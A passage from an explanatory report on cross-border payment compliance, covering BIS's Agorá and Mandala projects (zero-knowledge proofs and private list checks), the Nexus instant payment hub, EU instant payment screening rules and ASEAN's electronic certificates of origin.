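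| EU and United Kingdom | No general storage rule, but limits on sending personal data abroad |
| Japan | No general storage rule, but sending personal data abroad requires safeguards such as adequate protection or informed consent |
| United States | No general storage rule, but supervisors oversee how banks handle data |

The prototype deals with most of this by leaving customer data in each bank's own systems. The shared ledgers hold cryptographic proofs. A bank can compare these proofs with data it already has, but cannot recover the original data from them. A Korean bank could therefore keep its customer files in Korea and still use the platform.

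Excluding individuals also reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a company's payment data may contain an employee's name. The proofs may not count as anonymous in every jurisdiction, so privacy law could still apply to them. BIS wants the rulebook to make participants responsible for ensuring that their own transfers abroad are legal. The platform would probably face stricter rules if it expanded, since nearly half the jurisdictions in the FSB's survey require firms to store some data domestically.

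### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality is difficult here because the ledgers may change at different times. In the version of the furniture payment with two New York banks, the first bank could become insolvent after the deposits have changed on the unifying ledger but before its reserves have moved on the American one. Its liquidator might then claim the reserves, even though the second bank has already credited the Korean bank.

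The proposed solution attaches finality to the atomic settlement trigger, since every change to the ledgers follows from it. The trigger's legal meaning would vary by country. Some countries' insolvency laws may protect a payment once the instruction is irrevocable, while others may do so only once the payment has settled. The rulebook would specify whether the trigger marks irrevocability or settlement in each country. The design is supposed to ensure that an irrevocable payment always settles, so that the difference does no harm.

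Banks cannot achieve this by contract alone, because a contract does not override insolvency law. Some jurisdictions may also need to designate parts of the platform as a payment system. BIS acknowledges that the different legal effects could make the rules harder to apply consistently.

### Relying on another bank's flag

So far, the flags can stop a payment, but they don't let any bank skip a check. The BIS suggests exploring when banks could legally rely on one another's results.

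For the two German banks, which apply the same EU law, a signed flag would at least record that the first check took place. The Frankfurt bank's supervisor would probably still want to know which list the first bank used and how carefully it checked, and the flag does not include either detail.

Cryptured's *ECB backs Project Agorá Phase II for the Eurosystem* (2026) reports that on 18 November the ECB's Governing Council approved further participation in the project, with a testing phase due to run until December 2027. The decision does not commit the Eurosystem to a live service, and the ECB has left open whether it will provide central bank money on shared ledgers.

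## Project Mandala, where national rules become code

On Agorá, a pass flag records only that a bank signed it. Project Mandala, an earlier BIS experiment, tried to add proof of the check results. Before a payment started, a bank would run each country's rules as software and send that proof to the other banks. BIS (2024) announced a prototype in October 2024 with the central banks of Australia, Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. Nine commercial banks took part. The prototype was a proof of concept, and none of the banks committed to using it.

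Mandala lets a bank in one country apply another country's rule, so the check no longer has to take place at the last bank in the chain. A bank in Singapore could start a check against Malaysia's limit on foreign borrowing, and the bank in Malaysia could verify the result instead of repeating the work. Malaysia's rule still applies, unlike under mutual recognition, where Malaysia would accept Singapore's rules in place of its own.

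### The three parts of a node

Each participating bank and central bank runs its own copy of the software, called a node, with three parts:

- The peer-to-peer messaging system sends encrypted messages directly between nodes, without a central operator.
- The rules engine stores national rules in a form a computer can read and selects the ones that apply to a transaction.
- The proof engine runs the checks and produces evidence of the results.

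Each bank is responsible for keeping its node up to date and interprets the official rules for itself, as it does today. Two banks could therefore still encode the same law differently, but other banks could look up the encoded rules in advance.

To start a check, the sending bank enters the origin and destination countries, the type of transaction and the amount. For a Singapore lender paying out a loan to a Malaysian company, these might be Singapore, Malaysia, "loan drawdown" and the equivalent of 30 million ringgit (MYR). If the sending bank's node doesn't have the Malaysian rules, it requests them from the receiving bank's node or the central bank's. The rules engine then produces a checklist, which for this loan contains the public sanctions lists, the Malaysian bank's private list and Malaysia's borrowing limit. If the company later repays the loan, the checklist changes because the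 direction and transaction type are different.

These four facts can be enough to select a rule but not to apply it. Malaysia's limit covers only foreign-currency loans from foreign lenders that are not related to the borrower, and the four facts don't include whether the lender is the borrower's parent company. Unless the bank takes that from its customer data or defines a separate transaction type, the engine could apply the limit to a loan that the rule doesn't cover.

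### Proving a check against a public list

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Mandala, the statement is that a particular program compared a customer with a particular sanctions list and found no match. The check has four steps:

1. The Singapore bank gives the program its customer's details and the list.
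2. The program compares them, and other software generates a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly.
3. The bank sends the proof, the result and a hash of the list to the Malaysian bank. It does not send the customer's details.
4. The Malaysian bank's node verifies the proof and compares the hash with the one it expects.

A hash is a short value calculated from a file. Changing one letter in the list produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second list with the same hash. If the Singapore bank used Monday's list and a government added a name on Tuesday, the hashes would differ and the Malaysian bank could reject the proof. Banks screen payments again partly because the list may have changed since the last check, and comparing hashes addresses that concern.

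The verifying bank still has to know the hash of the current list. BIS used OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists from many governments, so the hash identified a version of that database. If a government had listed someone whom OpenSanctions had not yet added, that person could pass with a valid proof. Later versions of Mandala could use the official lists directly.

Verifying a proof is almost instant, but generating one takes much more computing. In a BIS benchmark, proving hashing, one of the operations involved, took between 82 and 213 seconds on three machines with ordinary graphics processors, and 18 or 30 seconds on machines with chips that engineers can configure for a single task. It cost between 1.3 and 5 US cents with the graphics processors and less than one cent with the configurable chips. These figures cover a single operation on a fixed amount of data, so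 they don't show how long a full sanctions check would take.

### Checking a private list without sharing it

Many banks also have private lists of people and firms they won't deal with. The Malaysian bank may not want to share its list, and the Singapore bank may not want to share its customer's name. Secure multi-party computation lets them check whether the customer is on the list without either bank revealing its data to the other.

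As an example with small numbers, suppose the software turns the customer's name into 7. The Singapore bank multiplies it by a secret number, 5, and sends 35. The Malaysian bank multiplies that by its own secret number, 3, and returns 105. It also multiplies the number for each name on its list by 3 and sends the results in scrambled form. The Singapore bank divides 105 by 5 and gets 21, which is the customer's number multiplied by the Malaysian bank's secret number. If 21 is on the scrambled list, the customer is on the private list.

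With ordinary numbers, the Singapore bank could discover the secret 3 by dividing 105 by 35. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, where working backwards in this way is not feasible. With x as the customer, r and k as the two banks' secrets, and H1 as a hash function, the steps are:

A = r · H1(x)

B = k · A

r⁻¹ · B = k · H1(x)

The Malaysian bank sends each name y on its list as H2(H1(y), k · H1(y)), where H2 is a second hash function. The Singapore bank calculates the same expression for x and looks for a match.

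This version came from a company called Silence Laboratories. BIS had also tried one based on Google's software, but a bank that broke that protocol's rules might have exposed private data. The Silence Laboratories version stops if it detects possible cheating.

The protocol, as BIS describes it, finds only exact matches, because "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" have unrelated hashes. Ordinary screening filters also match similar spellings, which causes false alarms but catches variants. Companies can avoid the problem with a legal entity identifier, a standard 20-character code, and Mandala used these codes where they were available. But few companies have one, and people on a sanctions list may be the least likely to use it.

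The answer also reveals to the Singapore bank whether its customer is on the Malaysian bank's list. The Singapore bank could try to reconstruct the list by testing thousands of names, but each name requires a new exchange, so the Malaysian bank could notice and refuse.

### A Malaysian loan above the limit

Suppose a Malaysian company owes the equivalent of MYR 80 million in foreign currency to unrelated lenders abroad and wants to draw another MYR 30 million from a lender in Singapore, bringing its total to MYR 110 million. At the time of the experiment, a company needed approval from Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, to take such borrowing above MYR 100 million.

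Without Mandala, the lender's bank screens the payment and sends the money. The Malaysian bank screens it again, then asks the borrower to confirm its total debt and provide the approval letter. If the borrower never got approval, the Malaysian bank rejects the payment and returns the money. If the loan goes ahead, the bank reports it to the central bank, which tracks drawdowns and repayments by hand.

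With Mandala, the check against the limit comes before the payment. The central bank knows about the 80 million and the commercial bank knows about the 30 million, and they can find out whether the total is too high without exchanging those figures:

1. The central bank adds a secret random number, say 517, to the existing debt of 80. The commercial bank receives only the sum, 597.
2. The commercial bank adds the new loan of 30 and gets 627.
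3. The central bank adds 517 to the limit of 100 and gets 617.
4. The two nodes compare 627 with 617 one binary digit at a time, without revealing either number to the other side.

Since 627 is larger, the loan would exceed the limit. The secret number doesn't affect the result because it is on both sides of the comparison. In the prototype, the Malaysian bank made this calculation with the central bank after the Singapore bank shared the loan details. BIS also described a simpler option in which the central bank does the whole calculation itself.

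The central bank's node then searches its records for an approval. If it finds one, the check passes, and the loan gets an identifier that the borrower can reuse when it repays instead of producing the letter again. Otherwise, the payment doesn't start. The central bank can also see the failed attempt immediately, whereas today it usually learns of one later from the Malaysian bank.

The calculation protects the borrower's privacy more from the commercial bank than from the central bank. The commercial bank no longer needs to know the borrower's total foreign debt. The central bank still learns the size of the new loan, because the commercial bank reports it when the transfer takes place.

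### A Korean purchase with an offset

In BIS's other example, a Korean company buys unlisted debt securities from an Australian company and pays for part of them by cancelling existing obligations between the two. If the securities cost US$150,000 and the companies offset US$60,000, the Korean company has to send only US$90,000.

Korean rules set separate thresholds for these three amounts:

| Amount | In this example | Up to $5,000 | Above $5,000, up to $100,000 | Above $100,000 |
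|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities bought | $150,000 | No report | No report, unless the year's total exceeds $100,000 | Report to the Bank of Korea |
| Offset | $60,000 | No report | Report to a foreign exchange bank, or to the Bank of Korea if the offset involves more than two parties | Same as for $5,000 to $100,000 |
| Money sent | $90,000 | No report | Foreign exchange bank verifies the purpose | Same as for $5,000 to $100,000 |

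The purchase is above US$100,000, so the company must report it to the Bank of Korea and obtain a certificate before its bank can send the money. The offset is between two companies, so the report on it goes to a foreign exchange bank, a commercial bank authorised to handle such transactions. The bank must also verify the purpose of the US$90,000 transfer. A program that checked only the amount in the payment message could miss the report to the Bank of Korea, because US$90,000 is below the US$100,000 threshold.

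The yearly total includes only purchases above US$5,000 and resets on 1 January. If the company bought securities for US$60,000 twice in one year, the second purchase would bring the total to US$120,000 and require a report. Twenty-one purchases of US$5,000, worth US$105,000 together, would not count. The sending bank calculates the total from its own records, so a company able to split its purchases between two banks might stay below the threshold at both.

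Mandala automates these comparisons and notifies the authorities when an amount is over a threshold. The purpose of a transfer is harder to verify automatically. Software can record that a bank employee has accepted an explanation, but the employee still has to judge whether it is true.

### Proofs, signatures and payments

The type of evidence depends on the check:

| Check | Who runs it | Evidence for other banks |
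|---|---|---|
| Public sanctions lists | Sending bank | Zero-knowledge proof |
| A bank's private list | Both banks | Commercial bank's signature |
| Malaysian borrowing limit | Central bank, alone or with a commercial bank | Central bank's signature |
| Korean thresholds | Sending bank | None |

Only the first check produces a zero-knowledge proof. The signatures are attestations, like Agorá's flags. The Australian bank gets no evidence that the Korean bank applied the Korean thresholds correctly. A signature may be enough for the Malaysian limit, since it comes from the authority that enforces the rule.

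Mandala groups the evidence for a transaction into a set and gives the set a compliance check identifier. For a Swift payment, the sending bank's node sends the evidence directly to the receiving bank's node. The Swift message contains only the identifier, in an existing field for instructions to the recipient's bank. The receiving node uses the identifier to find and verify the evidence. BIS tested this with two simulated banks in Swift's experimental environment, using the Korean case.

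For the Malaysian case, BIS used digital central bank money on a test network. The Singapore bank locks the money in a smart contract called a policy wrapper, which issues an equal number of wrapped tokens. The wrapper transfers these tokens only if other smart contracts have verified every piece of evidence. The Malaysian bank can then exchange the tokens for the original money.

If the evidence is invalid, the wrapper stops the payment automatically, but a Swift message can still arrive, and the receiving bank has to decide what to do about it.

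A Swift payment would also have to include the names that FATF's Recommendation 16 requires, so the receiving bank would learn the customer's name anyway. Hiding the name during the check therefore matters most when the check fails and the bank never sends the payment. The private lists and the company's debt records stay hidden whether or not the bank sends the payment.

### What a valid proof leaves open

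A valid proof shows that the program ran as specified on the information it received. If a bank enters the wrong customer, the proof can still be valid. The multi-party calculation rejects a negative loan amount, but it would accept a positive amount that is false. BIS suggests that regulators could spot-check the inputs to the proofs. This would help, but someone outside the bank would have to look at the underlying data.

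The prototype also left out identity systems, taking on new customers and finding out who really owns a company, which are among the harder parts of compliance. If a listed person owns a company that isn't on any list, Mandala would correctly report no match for the company.

BIS encoded only numerical rules and list comparisons, so it has good evidence that software can apply a borrowing limit before a payment, but not that software can recognise suspicious behaviour. Recognising it may depend on seeing a pattern across many payments, which a check on a single payment would miss.

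BIS also did not measure how much time or money Mandala would save in a working bank. It says the system could reduce costs but that this needs more analysis. The reported efficiency gains are plausible predictions based mostly on comparing the steps in the old and new processes.

### The limits of writing law as code

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of designs for digital payment systems, found that several tried to enable compliance but justified their features with "abstract assumptions about what the law might require". It also distinguished between systems that prevent a breach and systems that detect one later so that authorities can punish it. Mandala is mainly preventive, so someone has to settle what a rule means before the transaction, whereas a court can do so afterwards, knowing the facts of the case.

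*Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) proposes a system that combines the rules of every jurisdiction concerned and allows a transfer only if it satisfies all of them. This is close to the acceptance rule written as software. The survey's criticism applies here too, because the proposal assumes that the payer has already met the requirements in the country the money is sent from. The system also needs a complete list of the jurisdictions concerned, but states don't agree on how to draw one up.

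Mandala avoids some of these difficulties by working with actual rules from particular countries. Numerical rules are still easy to copy incorrectly, and BIS's description of the project contains examples. Malaysia requires approval for borrowing above MYR 100 million, but the formula for the private calculation tests whether the total is below MYR 100 million. A loan that brought the total to exactly MYR 100 million would fail the test even though it needs no approval.

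BIS's summary of the Korean thresholds labels the highest band with the symbol for "up to" US$100,000, although the accompanying steps show that it should be "above". BIS also says in one place that the Korean buyer must report the purchase to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and in another that an Australian bank must. A person can notice these discrepancies and ask a lawyer, but a computer would apply whichever version someone had entered.

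Currency conversion causes a different problem. Suppose the Malaysian company with debts of MYR 80 million draws a loan of US$4.7 million. At 4.20 ringgit to the dollar, its total would be MYR 99.74 million and it would need no approval. At 4.30, its total would be MYR 100.21 million, which is over the MYR 100 million limit, and it would need approval. Before anyone can encode the limit, they have to know which day's exchange rate to use and whether to convert the older loans again, both of which the law may specify.

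Software also has to handle checks that are still unresolved. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AI agents make payments through a policy wrapper. If a requirement is pending, the agents can split the payment into parts and use escrow, which locks the money until the conditions are met. This is more flexible than refusing the payment, but splitting it can change which rules apply. Under the Korean thresholds, for example, parts of US$5,000 or less would no longer count toward the yearly total if the bank treated them as separate purchases.

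BIS suggests machine learning could eventually extract rules directly from legal texts. That might reduce copying errors and speed up updates, but an authority or a bank would still have to decide whether the extracted rule was right.

### Who is liable for relying on a proof

Mandala saves the most work if later banks rely on an earlier bank's proof. That would also reduce wrongful stops, but a listed person who got past the first bank would get past the others.

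BIS left legal liability out of the experiment and listed it as a question for later. Liability can be unclear when a node applies an outdated rule. Suppose Malaysia lowers its borrowing limit from MYR 100 million to MYR 90 million on Monday, but nobody updates the central bank's node until Wednesday. On Tuesday, a company owing MYR 60 million draws another MYR 35 million. Its total of MYR 95 million is under the old limit, so the central bank's node signs the result, although the loan now needs approval. The sending bank used the rule it received, the receiving bank relied on a valid signature, and the central bank had already changed the law. BIS doesn't say which of them should be responsible.

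A second problem is that the first bank may make a mistake even when the rule is current. If the receiving bank relied on the proof instead of screening the customer itself, its supervisor might still hold it liable. It could try to recover its losses from the first bank, but a contract between them wouldn't necessarily protect it from a penalty. BIS acknowledges that regulators would have to approve the use of proofs before banks could adopt the system widely. It also says that a receiving bank may still screen against the public lists itself, and if every bank did so, Mandala would add a check without removing any.

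In the furniture payment, a Mandala proof would give the Frankfurt bank's supervisor evidence of which list and which program the first German bank used, which an Agorá flag doesn't provide. The supervisor could approve the program once and then let the Frankfurt bank verify proofs from it. For the New York bank to rely on a proof, the program would have to use the American lists, and American authorities would have to accept a check that a German bank had run.

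BIS also asks who would be responsible for the safety and reliability of the network as a whole. Since each bank runs its own node, no central operator is responsible for a failure that affects all of them. Responsibility for the policy wrapper has to be settled separately because the wrapper holds money. If a fault in it locked a payment that had passed every check, the lender would need to know who was legally liable.

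### The second phase

BIS announced a second phase in November 2025. The central banks of India, Kuwait and the Philippines joined those of Australia, Malaysia and Singapore. The Bank of France, which had contributed to the first phase, became a partner. The Bank of Korea is not on the new list of partners, and BIS gives no reason. The second phase is meant to measure the benefits, cover more kinds of transaction and find out whether other platforms could use the system. BIS listed it as ongoing in its last update, on 30 November 2025, and gave no results.

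Singapore's central bank has since tested zero-knowledge proofs for another purpose. Shareef's *Two central banks. No shared ledger. A big lesson for small states* describes Project Simbolon, which the central banks of Singapore and Germany announced on 16 November 2026. The banks exchanged digital euros and Singapore dollars on two separate ledgers, and used the proofs so that each system could verify that the settlement conditions had been met on the other. This is encouraging evidence that central banks can use such proofs without sharing a platform, but settlement conditions are much easier to define than most legal duties.

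## Linked instant payment systems, where checks must finish within a minute

An instant payment system moves money between accounts in the same country within seconds, at any hour. More than 70 countries have one, according to BIS's *Project Nexus* (2024). Some countries have begun to link their systems so that customers can pay someone abroad from their usual banking app. The banks then have seconds to finish checks that can take a correspondent bank days. Project Mandala would complete these checks before the payment starts.

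### Links between pairs of countries

Singapore and Thailand were the first to link their instant payment systems, in April 2021. Singapore and India followed in February 2023, connecting Singapore's PayNow with India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Customers can send a payment using a mobile number or a UPI identity instead of an account number. The IMF's *Southeast Asia's Payment Push* (2025) also lists a link between Thailand and Malaysia.

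The Singapore–India link is good evidence that two countries can exchange instant payments while keeping separate domestic systems. It is weaker evidence about screening, because BIS does not report how many lawful payments the banks on either side reject. BIS concluded from the existing links that each link is complex to build. Banks and system operators have to change their software and negotiate contracts, and repeat much of that work for each new country. Dispute procedures may also differ from link to link.

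Linking every pair of n countries directly takes n(n−1)/2 links, since each country needs a link to n−1 others and every link serves two countries. Six countries need 15 links, and 70 need 2,415. With a hub, each country needs one connection, so 70 countries need 70.

A hub reduces engineering work much more than legal work. A payment from Thailand to India falls under Thai and Indian law however the systems connect, and a payment from India to Thailand may face different currency rules. Six countries still have 30 possible combinations of sending and receiving rules.

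### A payment through Nexus

BIS designed the Nexus hub with central banks, and a separate company is now building it. Nexus passes messages between domestic payment systems but holds no money. Each cross-border payment consists of two domestic payments. A currency exchange provider receives the first in one currency and pays out the second in the other.

BIS illustrates the process with a payment from the euro area to Singapore, although the euro area has not joined. The sender wants the recipient to get S$135.

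1. Exchange providers give Nexus their rates in advance. The sender's bank requests quotes, which come only from providers that have already approved it as a customer, and chooses one. It shows the sender that €100 will leave the account and S$135 will arrive.
2. The sender enters the recipient's phone number. A directory in Singapore gives the sender's bank the account details and the recipient's full name, while the sender may see only "W\*\* L\*\*\*".
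3. In some cases, Nexus asks the recipient's bank for more information about the recipient, which the sender's bank can use for screening.
4. Once the sender confirms, the sender's bank debits €100, keeps a fee of €1.50 and sends €98.50 to the exchange provider's euro account.
5. Nexus checks the quote and applies the exchange rate of 1.3774, which gives S$135.67.
6. The instruction goes to the bank where the exchange provider keeps its Singapore dollars, and then to the recipient's bank, which runs its compliance checks.
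7. If the recipient's bank accepts, Singapore's system transfers the S$135.67. The bank keeps S$0.67 and credits the recipient with S$135.

The two fees come to about €1.99, or 2% of the payment. The exchange provider charges no fee but builds its profit into the rate, so the full cost is somewhat higher.

Nexus does no sanctions screening itself. The work falls to the institutions along the way:

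| Institution | Whom it knows directly | Screens the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's bank | The sender | Yes |
| Bank holding the exchange provider's euros | The exchange provider | Usually |
| Exchange provider | The sender's bank | Usually not |
| Bank holding the exchange provider's Singapore dollars | The exchange provider | Usually |
| Recipient's bank | The recipient | Yes |

Up to four banks may therefore screen a payment that involves two jurisdictions. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, four banks would stop 7.8% of lawful payments, the same share as in the correspondent chain. If the sender's bank belongs to both domestic systems and does its own currency exchange, only two banks screen the payment, and they would stop 4%.

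Nexus in its present form could not carry the furniture payment, even if Germany and Malaysia were both connected. It handles only payments from the sender's currency into the recipient's, so the retailer would have to pay in euros and the manufacturer would have to accept ringgit. That payment would not pass through a bank in New York, so the American check might no longer apply. BIS expects to add intermediary currencies later for pairs of countries that few exchange providers serve, and a third country's checks could then apply again.

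The amount might also exceed the cap Nexus applies, which is the lower of the two domestic systems' caps. Domestic caps range from a few hundred dollars to over a million, and countries and banks can set lower ones for payments abroad.

### When screening finds a possible match

The BIS aims for most Nexus payments to arrive within 60 seconds, because each one uses two domestic systems and most of those finish within 30. Software can compare a name with a list in that time, but nobody can investigate a possible match. If a bank's filter flags 2% of 100,000 incoming payments a day, its staff have 2,000 to review. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work every day.

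The Nexus rulebook handles this by having the sender's bank mark each payment as time-critical or not. Both kinds go through screening immediately, but a possible match has different consequences:

- If the payment is time-critical, the recipient's bank must reject it, even though the match is probably false.
- If it is not, the recipient's bank may accept the payment without crediting the recipient yet, and investigate for up to a few hours. The sender learns that the payment will be late.

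A taxi fare is time-critical because the driver needs to know at once whether the money is coming, while a bill can usually wait. BIS did not plan to support payments to merchants at launch, so most early payments could probably take the slower route. The 60-second target then applies to payments that the checks do not flag, and people whose names resemble a listed person's will regularly wait longer.

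If any participant rejects a payment, Nexus reverses the whole process and the sender gets the money back. BIS's screening procedure also ends in a rejection when a screening match turns out to be real. A bank that has to freeze the money could not send it back, so the rulebook would need to allow for freezes.

Better data can prevent some false alarms. A sender may misspell the recipient's name, but the recipient's bank has usually verified it, and a date of birth can separate two people with the same name. The rulebook therefore lets the two banks exchange verified information about their customers. BIS's *Project Nexus* (2023), an earlier report on a prototype, called sanctions screening one of the project's most difficult problems because data protection law can limit this exchange, or banks may believe it does. Under older technical documentation from BIS, the recipient's bank can choose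 whether to share anything beyond the basic account details. A cautious bank could refuse, but more of its own customers' payments would then be delayed.

### National law and joint oversight

Countries that join Nexus keep their own rules on sanctions, money laundering and capital flows, and the Nexus rulebook adds common requirements on top. For example, countries often require senders to state the purpose of a payment, and each has its own list of purpose codes. Nexus asks every country to translate its codes into one international set, so a Thai bank does not have to learn India's list. India can still prohibit a purpose that Thailand allows.

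Data rules are handled similarly. By default, several countries share a cloud gateway but keep their customers' payment data in separate databases. A country that requires data to be processed domestically can have a gateway in its own data centre, and its payment system operator pays the extra cost.

The rulebook also sets minimum protections against fraud. The sender's bank must use multi-factor authentication, run fraud checks in real time and show the recipient's name whenever possible. The bank should also limit how many phone numbers a customer can look up without making a payment, since scammers could otherwise use the directory to collect names.

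BIS proposed a joint oversight forum of central banks and regulators from the participating countries to supervise the organisation that runs Nexus. The forum's main legal task would be to identify conflicting requirements on Nexus, such as two countries' incompatible demands about data. It would try to reach consensus and could hold a vote if that failed. It would not check payments or decide whether a bank had screened a payment properly.

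The regulator in the organisation's home country would lead the forum and have final authority in overseeing Nexus. Other regulators could still use their own powers, although BIS would prefer them to coordinate. A vote could therefore decide what the forum asks of Nexus, but could not force India to accept a payment that Indian law forbids. Some central banks would be both owners and overseers, and BIS recommends that they separate the two roles internally.

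### Plans for a 2027 start

Nexus left BIS in April 2025 and became a company, Nexus Global Payments. Central Banking's *Nexus's new CEO on the future of the cross-border payments platform* describes it as a Singapore-based non-profit owned by five countries, represented by the central banks of India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Under BIS's design, Singapore's regulator would be the lead overseer because the company is based there.

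Indonesia helped design Nexus but was at first only an observer of the company. It became a full member in February 2026, according to Central Banking's *Bank Indonesia becomes full member of Nexus*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the company has hired a joint venture of two payment operators, Malaysia's PayNet and Singapore's NETS, to build and run the platform.

In March 2026, an official of the Philippine central bank said that the Nexus platform was under construction and that countries would begin joining in mid-2027, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines nears seamless cross-border payments with Project Nexus link* (2026). That would leave about half a year before the G20's deadline for faster and cheaper payments. Nexus has not yet shown how many real payments its checks would delay. Its prototype connected copies of the payment systems of the euro area, Malaysia and Singapore,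 and used invented customer data.

Countries are also still linking their systems in pairs. The ECB announced in *Eurosystem moves forward on work to connect TIPS* (2025) that it would start building a link between TIPS, the Eurosystem's instant payment service, and India's UPI. It decided only to continue studying whether a connection to Nexus was feasible. Europe may therefore have a direct link to India before it can connect through the Nexus hub, if it ever can.

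### Screening customers instead of payments

Instant payments in euros must arrive within ten seconds, as Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to screen their own customers against EU sanctions at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment against them. This largely removes the conflict between speed and sanctions screening for these payments.

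EU lawmakers made the change because banks had been rejecting flagged payments they had no time to investigate, although most of the flags were false. Suppose a customer in Spain has the same name as a listed person and receives ten instant payments a month. Under the old method, the banks at both ends might stop all ten. Now the Spanish bank compares the customer with the list and uses the passport details it already has to clear the false match. It repeats the comparison every day, before anyone is waiting for a payment.

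A daily check alone could miss a person the EU adds to its list later that day, so the regulation also requires a new check immediately after any change takes effect (text reproduced in Better Regulation, *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers*, 2024). If a customer is listed, the bank must block instant payments from the account and freeze any money that arrives.

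The exemption covers EU asset freezes and bans on making funds available to listed parties, but not trade restrictions, a member state's national sanctions or the sanctions of other countries. A bank may still have reasons to screen an instant payment for those. The furniture payment would not qualify because it is in dollars, so the Frankfurt bank would keep repeating the first German bank's check.

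The regulation separately requires the payer's bank to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before the payer approves a transfer. If the names almost match, for instance because of a missing accent, the bank shows the payer the name on the account. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, explains that the payer's bank must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account because the bank failed to make this check. If the recipient's bank caused the failure, it must compensate the payer's bank.

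### Why the EU's method is hard to extend

Under the EU's method, a German bank sending money to Spain relies on the Spanish bank to have screened the recipient. It can because both banks apply the same EU list, must check it daily, and have supervisors who enforce the same regulation. The EU's compensation rule also protects the German bank financially if the Spanish bank fails to screen.

Under this arrangement, if the Spanish bank misses a listed person, the German bank no longer provides a second check. This loss is probably smaller than it seems, because the Spanish bank has the recipient's identity documents, while the German bank may have only a name and an account number.

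In 2022 guidance, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, considered domestic instant payments less risky because it expects American banks to screen their own customers regularly. Payments involving accounts at foreign banks carry more risk, since those banks may not face similar rules and inspections. OFAC lets each bank decide whether and how to screen payments based on its own risks. It also encourages instant payment systems to let banks remove a suspicious payment from the automated process, much as Nexus does with payments that are not time-critical.

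In Australia, Australian Payments Plus' *NPP Requirements for Cross-Border Payments* requires banks to label every payment from abroad so the receiving bank can screen it automatically in real time.

The six members of Nexus could copy the EU by having every bank screen its customers daily against all six countries' sanctions lists. The computing would be fairly easy, but a Thai bank may have no legal duty to apply India's list, and Indian inspectors cannot enter its offices to check whether it does. If a customer appeared only on India's list, the bank would also need a lawful way to block that customer's payments to India while leaving the account otherwise usable. Starting with United Nations sanctions would be easier because all six countries already have to apply them, though each would still have to trust the others' supervision.

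The ECB's planned link with India will raise this problem for European banks. A German bank's daily check covers the German customer, but EU law does not oblige the Indian bank to check its own customer against the EU list. Somebody in Europe will therefore probably have to screen the Indian side of each payment while the customer waits.

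## Customs single windows, where certificates are issued abroad and decisions made at the border

Goods usually take days or weeks to cross a border, so customs authorities have much more time than banks handling instant payments. They also rely more on checks done abroad. An authority in the exporting country examines the goods or the producer's records and signs a certificate. Customs officers in the importing country use the certificate to decide whether to admit the goods and how much duty to charge, but they can still reject it.

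A single window is one electronic entry point where a trader files all the documents a country requires for import or export. Without one, a company importing wooden furniture might have to describe the same goods separately to customs, the plant health service and the forestry ministry.

Under Article 10.4 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, members only "shall endeavour" to have a single window (WTO, *Article 10*). But under the article's next paragraph, reproduced in the WTO's *Measure 10.4*, once a trader has filed a document or data through the window, the country's agencies may not request it again, except in urgent circumstances or under other limited exceptions that they make public.

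According to the WTO's *10.4* tracking page, implementation commitments reached 72.1% on 20 November 2026. If members meet their own deadlines, this would rise to 93.9% by the end of 2031 and 98.8% by 2050. The WTO compiles these figures from government notifications, so they don't measure how well the windows work.

Article 10.4 prevents Thai agencies from asking a trader for the same data twice, but it doesn't oblige Thailand to accept a certificate from Malaysia. The two countries need a separate agreement for that.

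### A consignment through the ASEAN Single Window

The ASEAN Single Window connects the national windows of countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Suppose the Malaysian furniture manufacturer sells $50,000 worth of wardrobes to a shop in Thailand, where the ordinary duty is 20%, or $10,000. If the ASEAN Trade in Goods Agreement (ATIGA) exempts wardrobes made in ASEAN, the shop can avoid the duty by proving that the wardrobes were made there.

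The usual proof is a certificate of origin called Form D. Goods can qualify if at least 40% of their value comes from ASEAN:

Regional value content = (export price − value of materials from outside ASEAN) / export price × 100%

If the manufacturer uses Chinese parts worth $28,000, the regional content is 44% and the wardrobes qualify. Goods can also qualify if production moves the imported materials into a different tariff heading. That wouldn't help here, because furniture parts come under the same heading as finished furniture.

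The certificate then goes through five steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) and provides information about its costs.
2. The ministry checks the application and issues an electronic Form D.
3. Malaysia's gateway sends the form to Thailand's national window, which passes it to Thai customs.
4. The shop refers to the form in its import declaration and claims the lower tariff.
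5. Thai customs compares the form with the declaration and decides whether to grant the claim.

Both countries apply the same rule of origin, but Malaysia's finding doesn't bind Thailand. The arrangement is therefore somewhere between mutual recognition and a separate check. A refusal has a milder effect than a failed sanctions check, because the wardrobes can still enter Thailand, though the shop has to pay the $10,000.

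ASEAN countries exchanged more than 900,000 electronic Forms D in 2021. By March 2026, they were also exchanging customs declaration documents and plant health certificates through the system, as ASEAN (2026) reports.

The connections can fail. MITI's *Final Notification of System Resumption for Applications of PCO under ATIGA* (2026) describes a fault that stopped Malaysia from sending or receiving the forms from 14 January. Normal service resumed on 20 January. Such an outage matters more now that traders can't count on paper forms, which importing customs authorities have been allowed to reject since January 2024, according to Singapore Customs' *Electronic Exchange of Form D via the ASEAN Single Window (ASW)*.

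ASEAN is planning a replacement for its Single Window that would connect more easily with outside systems. *ASEAN Single Window 2.0* (2025), from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, calls the current system a "closed loop" with ageing technology.

### Questions before and after clearance

Thai customs may question a Form D at random, or because it doubts that the form is genuine or that the information about origin is accurate. Under ATIGA's certification procedures, it sends the question to the Malaysian ministry, which has 90 days to reply. The ministry can examine the manufacturer's cost records, which Thai officials have no power to demand in Malaysia.

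Meanwhile, Thai customs can withhold the lower tariff but still release the wardrobes, for example against a deposit. It can't release them this way if it suspects fraud or if an import ban might apply. After the ministry sends its findings, Thailand makes the final decision on origin. The procedures allow 180 days for the whole process.

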